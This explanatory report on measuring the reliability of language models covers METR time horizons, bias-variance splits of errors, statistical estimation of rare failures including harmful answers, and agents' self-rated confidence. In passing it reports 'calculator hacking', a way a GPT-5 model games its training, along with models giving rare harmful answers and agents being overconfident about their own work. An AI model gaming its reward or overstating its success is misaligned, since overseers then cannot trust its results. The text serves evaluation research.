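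The data don't settle which curve is right. METR tested its curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A version of the standard curve with the same β for every model did best, and the Weibull curve and most of the others did nearly as well. METR's Weibull fit for Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for errors in the human times, has a 50 percent horizon 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon. Under a constant risk the ratio would be 3.1, so in this fit the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce that pattern. This explanation is also consistent with GPT-5's results near its horizon, where most failures came from differences between tasks.

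Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty in the range that matters most for high reliability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for the models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The calculated 99 percent horizons of 3 and 9 minutes both lie in this flat region. The difference between them may mean very little, because a model that succeeded on 99 percent of 3-minute tasks might do almost as well on 20-minute ones.

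### Why METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon

METR doesn't report time horizons for success rates above 80 percent, for several reasons. An accurate 99 percent horizon would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve and on any broken tasks. Three broken tasks among 228 would keep a perfect model below 99 percent overall. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have done so. Even if that is right, someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know its present horizon, which can't be worked out from the pace of growth alone.

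For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The same analysis implies an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The first is about ten times as long as the second, twice the ratio in the 2025 paper. Extending the curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, far shorter than in the 10-hour example, even though Opus 4.6 has a longer 50 percent horizon.

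Part of that gap comes from failures on easy tasks. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten it, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. METR checked this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Without those failures, the implied 99 percent horizon rises more than tenfold, from 20 seconds to 4 or 5 minutes.

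Estimates of long horizons are uncertain for a different reason, which is that the suite has few long tasks. According to METR, only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A few tasks can also change an estimate substantially. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a few machine-learning problems on which it did unusually well.

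The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates, used when nobody has completed a task, fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise would lower Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by perhaps 25 to 40 percent, though METR stresses that the correction is rough. But METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failed ones into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon.

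METR extended its tests to longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a 40-hour work week is the 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is still a tenth as long, the 80 percent horizon is 4 hours. The 99 percent horizon would then be about a minute on the standard curve and 35 minutes on Ord's. Both figures are extrapolations rather than measurements, and both are under 2 percent of a work week.

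Horizons on a company's own work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. An extrapolation of METR's results gives the best models an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

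These ratios are rough, because Naam derives the METR figures from a general index of capability, and a company's staff may judge success by a different standard from an automatic test. But METR also expects a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. A 10-hour horizon therefore does not guarantee that a model can do work that takes a company's own employees 10 hours.

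### Do longer tasks produce more erratic failures?

The time horizon shows how often models fail on long tasks, but not whether they fail the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* because it bears on a debate about the dangers of advanced AI. An AI that consistently pursued a wrong goal would pose a different danger from one that behaved unpredictably, like faulty industrial machinery.

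They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour over many attempts, and variance is the scatter around that average. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. If every attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula becomes simple. For an item with success rate s, the average squared error is 1 − s, bias² is (1 − s)², and the variance is s(1 − s). Over a whole test:

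error-incoherence = sum of s(1 − s) / sum of (1 − s)

Model C from the earlier section on repeated attempts and Model D both fail 10 percent of the time overall. Model C fails 10 percent of the time on each item and has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while Model D always fails on the same tenth of the items and has an error-incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them or how many actions they took. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

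Among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than those with less, while average accuracy was about the same in both groups. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, but because this comparison holds the question fixed, difficulty can't be the whole reason that longer attempts are less consistent. The comparison doesn't prove that length causes the incoherence, because an early wrong turn could make an attempt both longer and less predictable.

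By contrast, when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to backtrack and correct itself. Users therefore have no reason to choose a low reasoning setting to avoid erratic answers, but if an attempt runs much longer than usual for its question, it may be worth trying again.

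The results on model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also less scattered. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

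A model's error-incoherence can rise even as the model becomes less erratic in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model's accuracy improves from 50 to 90 percent on every item. Its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09 per item, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because its bias falls even faster. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", which makes it easier to mistake such a rise for more erratic behavior. RobertM criticized this definition in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, and also objected that the paper gives too much prominence to the settings in which larger models looked less coherent.

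The paper's prediction about advanced AI is less well supported than its measurements. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they used tasks with well-defined targets, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests, and they believe those goals were specified properly. Such tasks give a model little chance to show that it has learned the wrong goal. They acknowledge that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve. All the models they tested are also well behind current ones.

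Separating bias from variance still helps in deciding what to do about errors. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers therefore removes about 97 percent of the variance. Averaging could help more on long, hard problems, where errors tend to be scattered, than on elementary questions like those in Humanity's First Exam, where GPT-6.2 Astra's few errors were concentrated in a minority of families.

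Averaging also requires separate attempts from the same starting point. A user can compare ten answers to a physics question, but an agent that has already transferred a customer's money can't make nine more attempts. An agent could compare several proposed actions before acting, which reduces errors that vary between proposals but not errors they all share.

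## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 outputs will almost never appear in a test of a few hundred questions, but a popular service may produce it many times a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

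Testers can run very many trials, or they can use statistical methods that get more information from each trial. Engineers have used such methods for decades, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes their use on language models as "still in its infancy".

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a model gets through 300 items without a disqualifying error, and the tester picked the items independently from the normal mix of requests. The model's failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, the tester looks for the p at which a clean test would be only 5 percent likely:

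(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent (3 divided by 300). If the true rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such tests would produce a failure.

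Stricter limits require many more trials. A tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the loosest rate that the SIL 4 grade for safety equipment allows, and 300,000 to show a rate below one in 100,000. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the tester then needs about 474 trials to support the 1 percent limit.

Good models often fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Even at 0.1 percent, the chance is only 74 percent. One failure in 300 trials is therefore weak evidence that a model's rate is above 1 percent.

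The trials also have to be independent. Running each of 30 questions ten times gives 300 runs, but if the model always fails on the same items, as Model D does, the nine extra runs of each question add no information. The rule then gives a limit of about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

Repeating the same prompt works well for finding common failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5 percent on a set of safety prompts at temperature zero. If every prompt had that rate, three attempts at one prompt would have an 84 percent chance of showing no failure, while 100 attempts would nearly always show at least one. Models that looked alike after three attempts per prompt differed after 20 to 100.

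### Why measuring a rare failure takes millions of trials

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than putting an upper limit on it, because the number of failures in a test varies by chance. The typical size of this variation in the observed rate, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000 and the tester wants a standard error of a tenth of that, or one in a million. Solving for n gives

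n ≈ p / (standard error)² = 0.00001 / 0.000001² = 10,000,000

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten million trials produce about 100 failures. A count of 100 typically varies by √100, or 10, so the standard error is about 10 percent of the estimated rate. The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees, and a standard error of 1 percent takes about 10,000 failures.

An estimate falls within one standard error of the true rate only about two thirds of the time. To get within 10 percent of the true rate 95 percent of the time, the tester would need about 38 million trials. At one cent per answer, even ten million trials would cost $100,000, and the tester would have to pay again for each new version of the model.

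### Errors in the answer key

Paying for a larger test doesn't help if the answer key is less reliable than the model. Suppose the model fails on one question in 10,000 and the key is wrong on one in 1,000. In a test of 10,000 questions, the model will appear to fail about 11 times, but about ten of those apparent failures will be errors in the key.

Public benchmarks have far more mistakes than that. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of which developers regard as practically solved. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the benchmark's. They corrected the benchmark's wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or made no sense, such as a problem about cows in which ten stalls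 become twenty halfway through. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, 27 (9 percent) had a fault, although the paper's introduction gives 5 percent.

Cleaning GSM8K reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors were real. On SVAMP, another arithmetic set, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent errors came from bad questions. Developers had tended to explain the last few errors on such benchmarks that way.

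With the bad questions gone, Vendrow and colleagues found patterns in the real errors. One problem asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake 20 percent of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. These models are old, but their errors show that a failure can be rare across a benchmark and still be common on one type of question.

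The cleaning method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the wrong key. The cleaned sets are also too small to reveal very rare failures. A model that makes no mistakes on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions could still have a failure rate of about 1.1 percent by the rule of three.

Testers can avoid most mistakes in the answer key by generating questions from templates like those in *GSM-Symbolic*. A program then calculates each answer from a formula, and testers can generate as many questions as they have the resources to run.

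### Importance sampling

An ordinary test for rare failures uses nearly all its trials on inputs the model handles well. *Importance sampling* concentrates the trials on inputs that are likely to cause failures, then corrects the estimate for how much more often those inputs appear in the test than in normal use.

Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices, and 1 percent of the invoices list amounts in two currencies. The model fails on 5 percent of those and never on the others, but the tester doesn't know this. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, so an ordinary test of 1,000 invoices has a 61 percent chance of finding no failures.

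The tester suspects that two currencies cause trouble, so the tester picks such invoices half of the time. They are now 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, and each failure on one of them should therefore count as only a fiftieth of a failure. Ordinary invoices are about half as common as in normal use, so a failure on one of those should count about double. The general formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ) / Q(zᵢ)

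Here zᵢ is the i-th input in the test, and f(zᵢ) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if it succeeds. P is the probability of that input in normal use, and Q is its probability in the test. For a two-currency invoice, P/Q is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and for an ordinary one it is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

In a test of 1,000 invoices, about 500 have two currencies, and the model fails on about 25 of those. Weighting each failure by 0.02 gives an estimate of (25 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.0005, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 20 percent of the rate. A plain test would need about 51,000 invoices to be that precise.

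The estimate is right on average for any choice of Q, as long as every input that can cause a failure has some chance of selection. But a poor choice makes individual estimates vary widely. If the model occasionally failed on ordinary invoices, one such failure in the test would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate and raise it fivefold, from 0.0005 to about 0.0025. If the tester had left out ordinary invoices, the estimate would miss those failures, and the standard error would not reflect the omission. Testers therefore usually draw some share of the inputs from the normal mix. If that share is 10 percent, no failure can count more than ten times as much as it would in an ordinary test.

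### Failures that depend on a single number

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses a program to find a good Q automatically, with a technique statisticians call the cross-entropy method. The researchers turned nine GSM8K problems into templates with about 100,000 versions each and tested three small models on them. They asked each question several times and counted a failure when the majority vote was wrong. The program first picks all names and numbers equally often. It then notes which values appear in the failed questions, picks those values more often in the next round, and repeats this for ten rounds.

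The method saves work because the failures were far from evenly spread. In three cases that the researchers highlight, a single value accounted for most of them:

| Model | Value in the question | Share of possible values | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 1 in 15 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning) | the fraction 2/7 | 1 in 31 | 82% |
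| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | a field with an area of 35 | 1 in 9 | 81% |

When a problem specified one cup of water, Qwen tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. In one example, gpt-oss calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24, and Gemini had trouble with 35 × 43. A tester could hardly have guessed these values in advance, since people don't find 2/7 noticeably harder than 3/7. Failures on some other templates were much more scattered.

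The largest reduction in trials was for Gemini on the template about fields, where the adaptive method needed 156 times fewer than plain sampling for an equally precise estimate. On every other combination of model and template the reduction was 17-fold or less, and on a few there was practically none. The 156-fold reduction applied only to votes over 16 answers and nearly disappeared with four answers per vote. Voting, like averaging, leaves mainly the errors that recur on particular inputs, and only those are easy to find by searching over inputs. The researchers count each vote as one trial, so a trial with a 16-answer vote requires the model to write 16 answers under either method.

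On a template about fish attached to a shark or whale, all three models were right more than 99.9 percent of the time with 16 votes. Yet Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss, on 0.0614 percent of questions compared with 0.0254 percent. Qwen's failure rate was 0.15 percent with only four votes, so a user who asks only once should expect more failures than with 16.

Engineers call 99.9 percent reliability "three nines" and 99.999 percent "five nines". A million requests produce 1,000 failures at three nines and 10 at five nines. This is a hundredfold difference, although the paper describes it as an order of magnitude, which normally means tenfold.

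The lowest failure rate the researchers could measure was 170 per million, 17 times the rate that five nines allows. For some combinations they found no failures in a million votes, which gives an upper limit of 5.3 per million at their stricter confidence level of 99 percent. That would meet the five-nines standard for those templates. However, they drew the million votes from stored answers to about 100,000 questions, so a test with fresh answers might support only a looser limit.

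### Rare harmful answers to a single prompt

Testers can also apply importance sampling to the many possible answers to one prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* for plainly worded harmful requests, without tricks to get around a model's safety training. Deliberate misuse is outside ordinary reliability, but the statistical problem is the same.

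Researchers gave 313 requests to five small open models. For each request, they collected one answer at the most predictable setting and then 10,000 randomly sampled ones, and another model judged which answers were harmful. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 answers, it had given at least one to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The models' ranking also changed. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with one answer per request, but less safe with more than about 1,000.

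Even a figure of 74 percent is compatible with a model that refuses nearly every time. If every request had a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, 10,000 attempts per request would produce at least one harmful answer for about 63 percent of the requests.

To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an altered copy of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers. They did this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which they obtained by comparing its activity on harmful and harmless examples. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write that exact answer, divided by the probability that the copy would. If the original would write a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the copy would write it once in 1,000, that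 answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

With 500 to 1,000 samples, this method gave about the same estimates as 10,000 plain samples. It also worked for estimating how often answers to harmless questions contained flattery or invented facts, and it helped most where the bad answers were rarest. But 10,000 plain samples can't confirm an estimate of one in a million, and some of the published estimates are far lower than that.

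Rewording a request without changing its meaning often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. The researchers had another model rephrase almost every request 25 times. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from less than one in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the others.

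Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need an altered copy of the model. It starts many answers from the original model and gives each an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, it pauses and uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely each unfinished answer is to end in a failure, then groups the answers by that estimate. It makes more copies of the answers that seem likelier to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the shares so that each group's total stays the same. Suppose an unfinished answer with a share of 0.01 becomes ten copies with 0.001 each. If three of them end in failure, they add 0.003 to the estimate of the failure rate. This estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, although poor grouping makes it less precise. Testers can also reuse the finished answers if they later change their definition of a failure.

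### Models that outsiders can't open

Methods that use altered copies of a model or its internal activity require access to the model's inner workings, and outside testers don't have that access for most commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. They looked for runaway answers of 20,000 tokens or more, which cost a lot and are often useless.

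Their method divides one rare event into a chain of likelier ones. It first runs 1,000 prompts and finds the length that the longest tenth of the answers exceed. It makes small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeps the changed prompts that still exceed that length, and finds the longest tenth again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive lengths were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the answers in the last group, 33.5 percent reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying the steps gives the overall probability:

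0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The estimated failure rate is about one in 3,000, based on 3,700 prompts. An ordinary test of that size would have found about one failure, too few to measure the rate.

GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached the limit on 1.3 percent of prompts. In nearly all those cases it used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text, which is disqualifying for almost any task.

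These percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The prompts were random strings of 40 tokens generated from the vocabulary of a smaller model, and switching to a different smaller model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a controlled comparison between models and say explicitly that they are not rates users would see. The method's results agreed with plain sampling in the four cases they checked, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

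### Bounds that are certain

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, without the sampling error that affects all the estimates so far. With an open model, a tester can see the exact probability of each next token and multiply these to get the exact probability of any particular answer. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. A search program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability is at least as high as that sum, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

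Tree search can prove that a risk exists when ordinary tests find none. In one experiment with a small Llama model, each method could use about 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers, which put the probability of one below 5.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. The tree search showed that the probability was at least 0.4 in a million. The upper limit is more than 100,000 times the lower one, so the actual risk remains highly uncertain.

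More searching can raise the lower limit on the probability of failure, but showing that a model is safe requires an upper limit. In principle, a tester could get one by adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers and subtracting the total from one, but there are far too many harmless answers for a search to cover. In practice, upper limits still come from sampling and formulas like the rule of three.

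### Forecasting from a small test

A developer who has tested a model on 1,000 prompts may want to know how it will behave on a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from less than a century of records.

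The method needs a failure probability for each prompt, even for prompts that have never produced a failure. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will probably look safe in a test, but its probability is still useful information. The more prompts people send, the riskier the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern:

ln(1/pₙ) = c / nᵏ

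Here, about one prompt in n has a failure probability of at least pₙ, and c and k are constants. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in n. At 10,000 prompts it will be 2.67, a failure probability of about one in 460, and at 100,000 prompts it will be 1.78, or about one in 60. A developer who saw no failures in the test can therefore forecast that 100,000 prompts will include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

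The researchers tested this on older Claude models, mainly with requests for dangerous information. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was about 50-fold (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution produced forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

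Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could read directly from the model's token probabilities. But a real harmful answer can take many forms, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the total probability of a harmful answer for each prompt. They then used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70 percent, with good results.

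Both studies assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated more than a thousandfold, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to several billion would go well beyond what they checked.

### Comparing forecasts with real use

OpenAI compared such predictions with what happened after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used another model to count misbehaviour in these replies, then repeated the count on real conversations after the release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

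This method uses plain sampling, so the sample size limits how rare a failure it can detect. The researchers aimed to catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003 percent of conversations, or about one in 33,000. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high requires 100,000 conversations with no cases.

The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training that OpenAI first noticed in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

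For GPT-5.4, the method wasn't clearly better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. It did better for only 11 of 20 kinds. But among the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, it did better for eight of 11, and developers most need to know about these large changes before a release.

### The inputs and the judge

Every estimate in this section applies only to the inputs the testers used, or to the mix of inputs they assumed. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between Q and P, but the tester has to supply P. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, P gives every number in a template the same probability. Questions with one cup of water make up a fifteenth of the questions about sugar and water, but account for 86 percent of Qwen's failures on them. If half of real recipes used one cup, the failure rate for the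 same model would be about six and a half times the published one. Williams and colleagues come much closer to real use, but they left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. A law firm that uploads contracts therefore can't assume that their rates apply to its work.

The estimates also depend on who or what judges an output to be a failure. For one prompt, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three words, so even a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted. Their limit is certain, but it applies to how often those words appear. A judge that is usually right can also produce misleading results when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 10,000 answers to a request will include at least one false alarm 63 percent of the time. False alarms could account for much of a result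 like the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B unless someone checks the flagged answers.

Checking flagged answers is feasible because there are few of them. Failures that the judge misses are much harder to find because they are scattered among millions of unflagged answers. If a judge misses half of all failures, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the margin of error won't account for the missing half. Adaptive methods don't solve this problem, because they search for more of what the judge already recognizes. Comparing the estimate with real use doesn't solve it either if the same judge counts failures before and after release. Williams and colleagues kept their graders the same so that the two rates would be comparable, but both rates would leave out any kind of failure that those graders can't recognize.

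## Whether a model can flag its own failures

Even a precise failure rate doesn't show which outputs are bad. A company that knows 5 percent of its model's outputs are bad must check every output or accept the failures, unless some signal separates the bad outputs from the good ones. The most convenient signal would be the model's own confidence. If it were lower on most of the bad outputs, staff could check only the low-confidence outputs and use the rest unchecked.

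### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an output. *Calibration* is the agreement between these scores and the actual success rate, so outputs with a confidence of 80 percent should succeed 80 percent of the time. To measure it, testers sort outputs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its results:

calibration error = sum over groups of (nₖ / N) × |success rate of group k − mean confidence of group k|

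Here nₖ is the number of outputs in group k, and N is the total number of outputs.

*Discrimination* is the ability of the scores to rank good outputs above bad ones. The usual measure, AUROC, considers every possible pair of one good output and one bad output:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the good output has the higher confidence

A tie counts as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of about 0.5.

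Suppose Models G and H each produce 90 good outputs in every 100. G gives every output a confidence of 90 percent. H gives each good output 60 percent and each bad one 50 percent.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Suppose model G fails on a tenth of its outputs and gives every output a confidence score of 90 percent, while model H gives its good outputs 60 percent and its failures 50 percent. G is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a user find the failures because they are all the same. H is badly calibrated, yet a user can remove every failure by discarding outputs that score below 55 percent. A developer with enough past results can also correct H's calibration by relabelling 60 percent as 100 and 50 percent as 0, but no relabelling can separate G's good outputs from its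 bad ones.

The Brier score in the last row is the mean of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It combines calibration and discrimination, and G has the better Brier score here even though its confidence scores are useless. Rabanser and colleagues measure the predictability part of their overall reliability score entirely by one minus the Brier score, so G would get 0.91 for predictability and H 0.83. A model that succeeded 99 percent of the time and always gave a confidence of 99 percent would get 0.99, although its confidence scores would not help anyone tell which outputs were failures.

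### Checking only the doubtful outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are failures. Staff check the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence and find 30 of the failures. The other 900 contain 20 failures, so their failure rate is 2.2 percent, compared with 5 percent for all 1,000. Checking 100 outputs at random would have caught about five failures and left the rate among the rest at about 5 percent.

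This is *selective answering*, and its results depend on how many outputs the user holds back. A *risk–coverage curve* shows the full range of choices by plotting risk, the failure rate among answered items, against coverage, the share of items answered. In the example, risk is 5 percent at full coverage and 2.2 percent at 90 percent coverage. A perfect ranking would reduce risk to zero at 95 percent coverage, while confidence like Model G's would produce a flat curve.

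The low-coverage end of such a curve often looks better than the evidence supports. If the most confident 100 outputs contain no failures, the failure rate among outputs like them could still be as high as about 3 percent, by the rule of three. The curve also counts all failures equally, even though the 20 that staff missed could include the most harmful ones.

Flagging is also much less efficient when failures are rare. In the example, the flag caught 60 percent of bad outputs but also marked 7.4 percent of good ones. If the rates were the same for a model that failed once in 1,000 outputs, staff would have to check about 7,400 of every 100,000 outputs to find 60 failures, and they would miss the other 40.

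### How well agents rate their own work

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence in its solution from 0 to 100, considering factors such as errors during the run and ambiguities in the task. They chose self-ratings because people who use commercial models through the standard interfaces generally can't see the models' internal signals.

Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, have noticeably better calibration than earlier ones, which often expressed high confidence on tasks they failed. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but not on GAIA, the benchmark of research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On GAIA, then, models have become better at estimating how often they succeed but not at identifying which tasks they fail.

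Despite the gains on τ-bench, confidence scores are still not very useful there. The detailed plots show that all the agents were severely overconfident, and for most of them, discarding low-confidence results worked no better than discarding results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, where discrimination had stopped improving, most models could still raise their accuracy somewhat by leaving out low-confidence answers. The trend in discrimination is therefore a poor guide to which benchmark has the more useful confidence scores.

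Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions and the simulated customer's reactions may give an agent better clues about whether it has succeeded. The τ-bench results are also uncertain because they include few failures. An agent that succeeded 80 percent of the time would have only about 26 failed runs out of 130, and many of those would probably be repeated failures on the same few tasks.

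Faulty answer keys can also make an agent look overconfident, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence loses points if the key is wrong. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability more than any other part of reliability.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

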